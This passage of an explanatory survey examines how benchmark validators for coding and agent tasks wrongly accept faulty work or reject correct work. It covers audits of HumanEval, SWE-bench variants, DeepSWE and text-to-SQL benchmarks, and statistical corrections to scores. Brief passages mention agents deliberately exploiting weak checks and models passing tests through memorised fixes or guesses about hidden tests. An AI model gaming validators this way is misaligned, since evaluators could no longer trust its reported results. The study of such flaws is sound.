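Simulated users are easier to work with than real people in one respect, because they eventually reveal everything. Laban and Hayashi cite a study in which people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat did so only 34% of the time. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the simulated customer can also call tools, according to UK Government BEIS's documentation, so a wrong call by the customer could leave the system in the wrong state even if the agent gave perfect instructions.

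The validator can also overlook or misread an answer. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, the classifier labelled 44.2% of replies as answer attempts and 40.7% as requests for clarification. If the classifier mistakes a correct answer for a clarification request, the validator never scores it. Laban and Hayashi found that their classifier chose the right label 95.2% of the time and that extraction succeeded for 97.0% of attempts, or 93.4% for Python code.

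Despite these errors, they judged 97.8% of the conversations valid overall. An error in extracting a wrong answer usually doesn't change the verdict, and a later attempt may be extracted correctly. If only the last answer counted, a single error in extracting it would decide the verdict.

Scoring the last answer also causes problems when the model reports only what has changed. Suppose the assistant had ended the conversation about Leo's meeting with "It's now on Friday, and everything else stays the same." The user would understand this, but an extractor that reads only the final reply would find no time or length. Checking the calendar avoids the problem because the calendar holds the complete booking.

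## How often do validators accept wrong work?

A false accept looks like any other pass in a validator's results. To count false accepts, researchers have to retest work that has already passed, using more thorough tests.

### Eighty times as many tests for HumanEval

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 problems. They counted an average of 9.6 tests per problem in the original and used their tool, EvalPlus, to raise the average to 764. They named the enlarged benchmark HumanEval+.

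EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing test inputs to get about 30 new inputs per problem that are likely to cause trouble. A simple program then makes about 1,000 more by altering these according to their type, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Some of the altered inputs make no sense for the problem, so Liu and colleagues wrote conditions that every input must meet for 83 of the problems. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs.

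One problem is to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them and then turned the result into a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order. Sets of small numbers such as 2 and 3 tend to come out in order anyway, so the function passed every original test. It failed a new test in which both lists contained 6, 8 and 1.

GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+, so 20 of the 145 programs that the original tests had accepted were wrong, or about one in seven. Across 26 models, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% of its original value and pass@100 by up to 28.9%.

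Some rankings also changed. On HumanEval, the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied with ChatGPT at 73.2%, and Phind-CodeLlama scored 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama scored 67.1%, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama led ChatGPT by six problems and WizardCoder-CodeLlama by two, so the reversal is mainly evidence that the original order was unreliable.

Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects the 31st of every month because of missing brackets. No original test used such a date, so the fault had not affected results. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using the new inputs, because the fault would have made correct programs fail.

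### Patches that pass SWE-bench without fixing the bug

SWE-bench uses tests that developers wrote to check their own fixes. These developers had little reason to test for mistakes that only someone else would make.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks). The researchers ran these tests on the developers' fixes and on coding agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code to decide whether the original tests were too weak. They found 36 tasks where they were.

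In one case, the task was to make the plotting library seaborn handle missing values when fitting a curve to x and y. The original test removes x and y values from the same rows. A patch from an IBM agent drops missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. The patch passes the test but fails whenever only x is missing.

Other false accepts came from the way SWE-bench reads test results. Its parser searches a text log for each test's name and outcome, but it misread names when an entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. More than half the tasks had such errors in their lists of tests. Correcting the parser exposed 64 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified.

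With both corrections, 176 patches in Lite and 169 in Verified were found to have passed wrongly. This changed 18 of 44 leaderboard positions in Lite and 11 of 45 in Verified, mostly by a place or two. The top two agents on Verified fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to 53.6% each.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out that SWE-bench also skips many of a project's existing tests, because it runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request. When the researchers ran all of a project's test files on passing patches from three agents, 7.8% of the patches failed.

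Wang and colleagues then had a model write tests to distinguish each agent's patch from the developers' fix, and found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. A patch can behave differently without being wrong, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 to be certainly incorrect. Of the rest, four were correct and 51 remained uncertain, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of such studies by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026). The share of differing patches that are wrong could therefore be from 29% to 95%. Wang and colleagues estimate that weak validation inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points, which is probably too low because it counts only the certain cases.

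### Stronger tests for the same benchmark

Yu later tried a more aggressive method with a different team. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages.

In the first stage, the model writes new tests from the issue, the developers' fix and the existing tests. It then loosens tests that depend on incidental details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program traces which lines of code affect the fix or depend on it, and the model writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run yet.

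In the second stage, the model writes mutants, subtly wrong versions of the developers' fix that still pass the tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the fix. The model then adds a test to reject any wrong version that passes and relaxes any test that rejects a harmless variation.

Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, and 2,184 failed. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The agent in second place took the lead, although its score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%.

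Some of the newly failing patches may be correct. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks still required some peculiarity of the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. They also report that leaving out those 53 tasks lowers the average loss to 11.2 points. The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how many correct patches the tests rejected. Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted only 100 of the rejected patches by hand, attributing 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

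The studies of SWE-bench Verified give very different figures:

| Extra tests | Passing patches tested again | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) |
| All of the projects' own tests | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out the 53 tasks | 11,041 | 1,683 (15.2%) |
| SWE-ABS, after correcting the 53 tasks | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

UTBoost and SWE-ABS examined the same patches here, so the twentyfold difference comes from the tests. The stricter tests may also reject more correct work. OpenAI has found that even tests taken straight from pull requests reject some correct work.

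Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. The best agent solved only 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, and on a sample of 150 of its tasks, the same method cut scores by an average of 16.5 points.

When a request is new, developers may not have written tests for it, and people often let a model write them. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 449 repair tasks with model-written tests. Of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed these tests, 50 failed the benchmark's hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed. Both models are old by now, but a newer one could still misread an issue in the same way when writing the patch and the tests.

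### Code that no test runs and code that tests barely check

A wrong patch can pass because the tests never run the faulty code. This explains why some patches that had passed then failed when Wang and colleagues ran all of a project's test files. Fixing this is fairly mechanical, because software can list the lines that no test has run.

A wrongly accepted patch is harder to notice when the tests run the faulty code but don't check it closely. One Django issue was a request to change how the framework passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The password has to go into an environment variable, which accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts it to text first. The original test runs this code with the password "secret", which is already text. SWE-ABS's test used a numeric password, and 25 patches without the conversion failed it. It is debatable whether those patches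 failed to do what was requested, because the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

A test can also run a line without checking the result. For example, a test might call a function that adds up an expense claim and check only that the function doesn't crash. The line that does the addition then counts as covered even if the total is wrong.

Two experiments suggest that most of the missed faults are in code that the tests run. In SWE-ABS, the first batch of new tests exposed at least one wrong pass in each of 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised the count to 198, and adding tests against the mutants raised it to 251. The order of the steps may exaggerate the difference, because the first batch had probably reached much of the untested code already.

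What tests check evidently matters more than how many there are. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking HumanEval+. The first kept just enough tests to run every branch of the code that the full set runs, about 11 per problem, and caught only four of the 20 wrong GPT-4 programs. The second kept tests that had caught wrong programs by other models, about 14 per problem, and caught 16 of the 20.

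### Accepted programs in programming contests

Contest websites have unusually thorough tests, and many datasets for training and testing code models treat their verdicts as correct. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, checked those verdicts on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They took up to 200 accepted, human-written C++ programs for each of 106 problems and showed that 589 of the 20,375 programs (2.9%) were faulty.

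Xie and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, write up to 50 new inputs for each problem. They gave it only the problem statement and one accepted solution, so it could not copy the official tests or target a weakness in a particular program. They then ran every accepted program on these inputs.

A program that gives an unexpected output isn't necessarily wrong, because the expected output may be. Xie and colleagues therefore put each suspected fault through several checks:

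1. Eight accepted solutions had to agree on the expected output. In disputed cases, a slow program that tries every possibility settled the answer.
2. The program had to fail again when they repeated the run.
3. A larger vote among accepted programs had to support the expected output.
4. The difference had to be more than a rounding error.
5. The input had to be legal. A model wrote a checker for this from the problem statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would judge.

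After the repeat runs, 729 programs were still suspect. The larger vote cleared 125 of them, including 123 for a single problem on which the eight agreeing solutions had been wrong. Rounding errors explained another 15, which left 589. Of these, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. A model then wrote a new solution for each problem without seeing the disputed outputs, and its answers matched the expected output every time.

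Four other agents went through the same process, and together the five found 906 faulty programs. Each new agent found some that the others had missed, so the true number is probably higher. Xie and colleagues do not offer 2.9% as a rate for the whole site, because they took the first programs submitted for each problem, not a random sample. The figure also isn't a rate for language models, because people wrote the programs.

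The official tests were still slightly better overall. When Xie and colleagues reran them on programs that AtCoder had rejected, the tests caught 93.6% of the faults, while the five agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. The two sets miss different faults, so a validator using both would accept fewer wrong programs than one using either alone.

### Narrow inputs and loose matching

Testing on many random inputs doesn't catch many more errors if the inputs are all alike. In KernelBench, models write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and the validator compares their output with a reference on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the values in these inputs vary, but their size and memory layout do not. A kernel that works for only one size can therefore pass.

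Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests for them. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on a large collection of kernels that another team had generated. The collection's original checks had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. The overstatement might be larger or smaller for kernels from another model.

For some KernelBench tasks, testing a kernel on random numbers reveals almost nothing about whether it does the required computation. One task computes the softmax of a list, which turns it into positive numbers that add up to 1, and then averages them. The average of n such numbers is always 1/n, so a kernel that ignored its input and returned 1/n would pass every time.

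Loose matching of answers has a smaller effect in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents look up information and carry out tasks on websites. Zhu and colleagues put the overestimate at 1.4% to 5.2%. Some checks only search the reply for the expected words, which can go wrong in the same ways as in τ-bench. Others rely on a language model as the judge, whose accuracy nobody had measured. In one task, the agent must work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The expected answer is 63 minutes. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which adds up to 53.

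The error can be much larger if the check tests for a side effect of success instead of success itself. In CVE-Bench, agents attack deliberately vulnerable websites. One attack uses a SLEEP command to make the database pause. The validator checked whether the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, but it can appear there without the command running. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw had inflated performance by 32.5%. Agents can also exploit weak checks on purpose.

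### Would the project's maintainers accept the patch?

All of these studies replace one set of automatic checks with a stricter one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used human reviewers instead in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

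The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They said whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes, and why. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, but they may sometimes have guessed, because the human patches were already part of their projects and AI-written code can have a recognisable style.

METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches. The projects had already accepted all of them, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%. Code review evidently involves a good deal of personal judgement. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

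To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, maintainer acceptance was 34.9 points below the automatic score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

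The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences may reflect how strict those two people are.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 such patches for 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. The check was small, and METR had not chosen the patches at random.

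### Faulty patches and untidy ones

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Patches rejected for either of the first two reasons are false accepts. A patch that fixes the bug in untidy code is not, because it has done what the issue asked and SWE-bench's tests are not designed to measure tidiness. The 24-point gap includes rejections for all three reasons, so it is not a false-accept rate.

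The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its patches passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

The review differed from ordinary work in ways that could affect the result in either direction. The maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks, though METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook that the patches lacked new tests, which a project would normally require, and this favoured the AI patches.

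In METR's study, the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The study also covers old issues from a single benchmark, and all the models used the same agent software.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR considers this weak evidence that the gap is growing, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when only the leading model of each period is included.

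## How often do validators reject correct work?

A false reject looks like an ordinary model failure, so a low score gives a developer no obvious reason to suspect the tests. Finding one means comparing the tests with the request or reading the failed work. In 2026, OpenAI did this for two leading coding benchmarks. Most of the unfair tests it found either depended on a detail missing from the request or checked behaviour nobody had requested.

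### Unstated names and unrequested fixes

One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that give a variable's type. The project's developers fixed this partly by adding a function called `get_annotation`, and their test file begins by importing that function by name. The user's report doesn't mention the name. As OpenAI points out, a model can solve the problem with a differently named function, or with no new function at all. Python then stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, and the correct patch fails. SWE-bench's creators had tried to discard tasks of this kind but missed this one.

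One task from the mathematics library SymPy tests for fixes that its issue doesn't mention. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues, and made the function work when p is not prime. The task gives the model only the first issue, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

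In both cases the developers wrote tests for a change they had already made, so they had no reason to allow for a different solution. Language models that write tests without seeing any solution also tend to make them too strict. When Zhang and colleagues had seven coding agents write validators, the working validators erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

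OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks in 2024, when 93 developers screened 1,699 of SWE-bench's tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% for this or other faults. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests enforced particular details of the code in 35.5% of the 138 and checked behaviour missing from the description in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other problems.

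The 59.4% overstates the rate for the whole benchmark, because unfair tests make models fail and are therefore more common among tasks that a model fails. If the other 362 tasks had no such faults, the rate would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, because o3 may have passed some unfair tests by choosing the expected name. Both percentages count tasks rather than patches, and unfair tests can still accept some correct patches. The pyreverse tests, for example, would accept one that happened to call its function `get_annotation`.

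METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. Even if the issues had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would be about 0.1% to 19%.

The two studies also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had rejected a correct patch that a model had written. A model's patch may be wrong even if the tests are unfair. But both studies looked at tasks on which models fail, and if unfair tests had caused most of those failures, METR should have found more than one valid patch. Its result is some evidence that many failures came from errors in the models' patches, at least for the older models it tested.

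Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, also seems to have changed its view. An earlier review by the group called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low", but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Passing an unfair test from memory

A model can pass an over-strict test if its training data included the developers' fix. SWE-bench's tasks come from public projects, and many companies train models on those projects' code and release notes.

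The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning mentioned that `edit_only` might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. In total, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, including this one.

To look for memorised solutions more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task. GPT-5 was given the description, the fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. Another model then checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from another project's code. OpenAI published examples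 but no count of memorised tasks, so the extent of memorisation is unclear.

Over-strict tests therefore favour a model that remembers the fix over an equally skilled one that has never seen it. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6% on the full benchmark. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%. If that score covers all 500 tasks, it failed 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have remembered the missing details or guessed them from each project's conventions, or OpenAI's engineers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks.

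OpenAI therefore recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. The same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of memorisation there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### Faults in SWE-Bench Pro, and a repaired version

SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI maintains, has 731 public tasks that require longer changes. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of all 731 tasks.

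An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the tests and search the code examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

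Some of these tasks are broken because their tests are too weak, which causes false accepts. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. Without those tasks, the figures fall to 24.7% and 23.3%, so the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks could fail a model unfairly. The remaining broken tasks had tests that were too strict, instructions that left out a requirement the tests enforced, or instructions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, and some of those may also be faulty.

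Scale AI has since released a repaired version with 642 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that the company dropped 89 tasks and repaired 391 individually. The other 251 changed only through general improvements to the validator.

An automated audit flagged 387 tasks for revision, but its criteria also included wrong difficulty and tests that models could game. Two later audits compared instructions with tests and examined failed runs by four agents. They flagged 200 tasks, of which engineers repaired 68, discarded 89 and kept 43 unchanged. A repair went into the release only if a person or model, working from the edited instruction without seeing the old solution, could write a new one that passed the hidden tests. This is a good way to find missing requirements, because the new solution would probably fail if the instruction still omitted a function name that the tests import. However,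 one success doesn't guarantee that every other correct solution would pass.

In an outside comparison, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) ran the original reference solutions for 71 tasks under the old and new tests and got the same verdict for 68. This adds little evidence about whether the repair worked, because the old tests came with those solutions and were unlikely to reject them. Finding out would require running the new tests on correct solutions that the old tests rejected.

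### Datacurve's comparison with its own benchmark

Datacurve, a startup that builds training data for coding models, published a rival benchmark called DeepSWE in May 2026. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. Engineers, many of them maintainers of those projects, wrote each task from scratch. The tests check what the program does without referring to private function names.

Datacurve also audited SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. It ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 randomly chosen tasks per benchmark, for 900 trials each. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports 24% false rejects and 8.5% false accepts for SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the developers had reorganised a private helper function. An agent put the same logic directly into the main code and failed because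 the tests imported something that existed only in the developers' version.

VentureBeat reports that about a third of the validator's verdicts were wrong. It gives figures of 24% for correct patches rejected and 8.5% for wrong patches accepted. These must be shares of all trials, because they add up to 32.5%. VentureBeat's wording suggests that they are separate error rates for correct and wrong patches, but then the overall error rate would have to lie between 8.5% and 24%.

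The share of correct work that the validator rejected is therefore higher than 24%. Its exact size depends on how many trials passed. If half did, 100 trials would divide as follows:

| Validator's verdict | Judge: problem solved | Judge: problem not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 41.5 | 8.5 |
| Fail | 24 | 26 |

The validator would then have rejected 24 of 65.5 correct patches, or 37%, and accepted 8.5 of 34.5 wrong ones, or 25%.

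These figures are less certain than they might seem from 900 trials. An over-strict test tends to reject most correct attempts at its task, so as few as seven or eight of the 30 tasks could account for the whole 24%. The judge also makes mistakes, so its rate of disagreement with the validator is not a true error rate. *DeepSWE*, the published version of a talk by Datacurve engineer Shi (2026), notes that the company's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the two.

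Datacurve ran the audit and wrote one of the two benchmarks, and it would gain customers' attention if DeepSWE replaced its rival. Scale AI also sells evaluation services, so neither company is neutral. OpenAI found that roughly a quarter of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks could fail a model unfairly, which supports Datacurve's criticism of that benchmark, although OpenAI counted tasks and Datacurve counted trials.

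### Criticisms of DeepSWE

Datacurve released DeepSWE's tasks and the agents' runs, so outsiders could check its claims. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) applied each of the 113 reference solutions and ran the task's tests. Four solutions failed, and failed again when Kim reran them alone. The tests may be wrong or unstable, the reference solutions may be faulty, or the software around them may have changed since release. Until Datacurve finds the cause, a failure on those four tasks is not reliable evidence that an agent's work is wrong.

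*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises a bigger doubt about false accepts. For each patch that had passed, one AI agent listed the task's requirements and wrote tests for any that the patch seemed to violate. The agent kept only tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent, working from the task description alone, removed tests that checked for anything the task had not asked for.

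On DeepSWE, 1,240 of 2,848 passing patches failed at least one of the remaining tests. That is 43.5% of the passes and 19.9% of all trials, compared with Datacurve's 0.3%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method rejected 29.2% of the passes, or 15.0% of all trials. By this measure, DeepSWE's tests are weaker than SWE-Bench Pro's, which is the opposite of what Datacurve found.

The TestJack figures probably reflect a stricter standard as well as weak tests. One DeepSWE patch added a way to assign values to an array in reverse order, but failed because it mishandled new values taken from the same array. The task required negative steps, but the official tests took new values only from separate arrays, and a reviewer might consider the bug minor. DeepSWE's tasks also involve about five times as much new code as the other benchmark's, so there are more requirements to miss. The two benchmarks' trials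 also came from different sets of models.

TestJack examined only patches that had passed, so it provides no evidence against Datacurve's figure of 1.1% for false rejects. DeepSWE probably rejects correct work less often than SWE-Bench Pro does. But a validator that checks little will rarely reject correct work, and if TestJack is even partly right, this explains some of DeepSWE's low rate.

Shi acknowledges that DeepSWE has too few tasks about locating bugs or reorganising code. Datacurve runs every model with the same simple agent software. Kim objects that Datacurve's evidence that this is fair to all models comes from only ten tasks, each run once.

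### Wrong reference queries in text-to-SQL benchmarks

In text-to-SQL benchmarks, a mistake in the reference query can cause a false reject. Suppose the expense table from the Zurich trip gains a fourth receipt, for a second SBB train ticket, and the question is how many suppliers the traveller paid. A correct query counts each supplier once and returns 3. If the reference counts receipts instead, it returns 4, and the validator rejects the correct query. With only the original three receipts, both queries return 3 and the mistake has no effect.

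*SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 random questions from the BIRD benchmark by hand and found annotation errors in 68 of them (34%). 47 of the 68 errors remained in the corrected version that BIRD's maintainers published in November 2025.

The SALUS software automatically looks for errors in the reference. Four language models from different companies each write a query for the same question. If their results agree with one another but not with the reference, the reference is probably wrong. If each model is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the probability that all four are wrong and still agree is at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5%.

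Real models often make the same mistakes, so SALUS uses other evidence too. It compares the structure of the queries and looks for cues in the question, such as "how many", which usually calls for a count. It also estimates which model is most reliable for each type of query. On 298 human-labelled questions, its F1 score was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for a simple majority vote among the four models.

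SALUS estimates error rates of about 37% for BIRD and 27% for Spider across the full development sets, which researchers use to test systems before submission. Earlier audits of BIRD range from 7% to more than 50%, partly because they define errors differently. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues count ambiguous questions and inconsistent data as errors, as well as faulty SQL. Their manual check gave a result close to the automatic estimate, which makes a rate of around a third plausible under that broad definition.

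Even if a third of references are wrong, fewer than a third of correct queries may fail. Leading systems score above 80% on BIRD. If 37% of the references were wrong and no correct query could match them, a system that answered every question correctly would score only 63%. So either many of the faulty references return the right result by luck, like the one that counts three receipts, or the leading systems pass by making the same mistakes as the annotators. The comparison is rough because the leaderboard uses a hidden test set, though Zhou, Colaco and colleagues found signs that it has similar errors.

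### Failures caused by the test environment

Correct work can also fail because of the computer that runs the tests. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it warned that developers sometimes had trouble setting up the original benchmark's environments, and that tests could then fail "regardless of the solution". The operating system or Python version alone can cause this.

In an extreme case, all 113 reference solutions failed in Kim's first run of DeepSWE because the rented machine lacked a plugin for Docker, the software that starts the sandbox. Kim suspected the machine because it was unlikely that every task had its own fault. If the missing plugin had affected only four tasks, the problem would have been much harder to distinguish from faults in the tasks themselves.

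A test may also stop working after release. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page records the removal of outdated tests, including some that required the year to be 2025. Such a test can accept a correct patch on 31 December 2025 and reject it the next day. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) calls this change task drift and also attributes it to new package versions and the websites or online services a task relies on. The paper describes repairs to Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through the command line. The checks made for these repairs covered time limits and whether agents or even the reference solution reached the memory or disk limit.

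Evaluators can leave out tasks that don't run properly on their machines. Epoch AI uses only the 484 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own systems. For DeepSWE, Epoch AI reports scores that exclude errors caused by the model's provider or the computing infrastructure but count agent timeouts as failures. This distinction isn't always clear, because an agent may time out when the provider responds slowly.

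## How do validator errors distort scores, repeated sampling and training?

A benchmark reports how many artifacts pass, but its readers want to know how many are correct. Let q be the share of a model's artifacts that are correct, t the chance that a correct one passes, and f the chance that a wrong one does. The passes consist of correct artifacts that the validator accepts, which make up tq of the total, and false accepts, which make up f(1 − q). The observed pass rate is therefore

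a = tq + f(1 − q) = f + (t − f)q.

Suppose a validator accepts a fraction t = 80% of correct work and f = 10% of wrong work. A model with a true success rate of 50% then scores 45%, and one with a true rate of 70% scores 59%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14 because the validator's errors multiply every difference in true rate by t − f, which is 0.7 here. The errors cancel out at a true rate of one third, so scores are too high below that rate and too low above it.

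The rate f is the share of faulty programs that the tests accept, which differs from the share of accepted programs that are faulty. Going by the enlarged tests of HumanEval+, 39 of GPT-4's HumanEval programs were faulty. The original tests had accepted 20 of those, so f was 20/39, or 51%. Those 20 were only about one in seven of the programs that the original tests accepted. They raised GPT-4's score by only 12 percentage points because GPT-4 wrote few faulty programs.

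### Correcting the score

Solving the equation for q gives

q = (a − f) / (t − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. It turns the 59% above back into 70%. Developers need t and f to use it, so people have to label a sample of artifacts as correct or wrong.

The equation holds for any model if t and f come from that model's own artifacts. Rates measured on one model may not suit another. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, f rose almost in step with ability. If two models with these values of f are each right half the time, and all correct work passes, they score 50.8% and 65.5%. Correcting both scores with an f of 10% gives 45% and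 62%, which slightly widens the false difference. The other rate, t, can also differ, for instance if one model has memorized a function name that an unfair test requires.

Small labelled samples also make the estimated success rate imprecise. If 2 of 20 wrong artifacts passed, the estimate of f is 10%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With t at 80% and an observed pass rate of 45%, the true success rate could be from 28% to 56%. The formula can give a negative success rate if the pass rate is lower than the estimate of f.

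The correction also becomes unreliable when t is close to f. An error of one point in the pass rate becomes 1/(t − f) points in the corrected score, which is 1.4 points if t − f is 0.7 and 10 points if it is 0.1. If t equals f, all models get the same expected pass rate, and no formula can recover the differences between them.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need t or f. The developer adjusts the pass rate of a large unlabelled set by the average difference between verdict and truth in a labelled sample. If 45% of the large set pass, and in a labelled sample of 100 the validator passes 44 but people judge 49 correct, the developer adds five percentage points and estimates 50%. In simulations, this method was less biased than the Rogan–Gladen correction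 and gave narrower confidence intervals. The study is about language models as judges, but the same equations apply to any validator that returns pass or fail.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) keep t and f in the calculation but restrict them to ranges that fit the labelled sample. They also group artifacts by the judge's confidence and estimate the rates separately for each group. Together, these changes reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested, and helped most when there were few human labels.

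### Trying again until something passes

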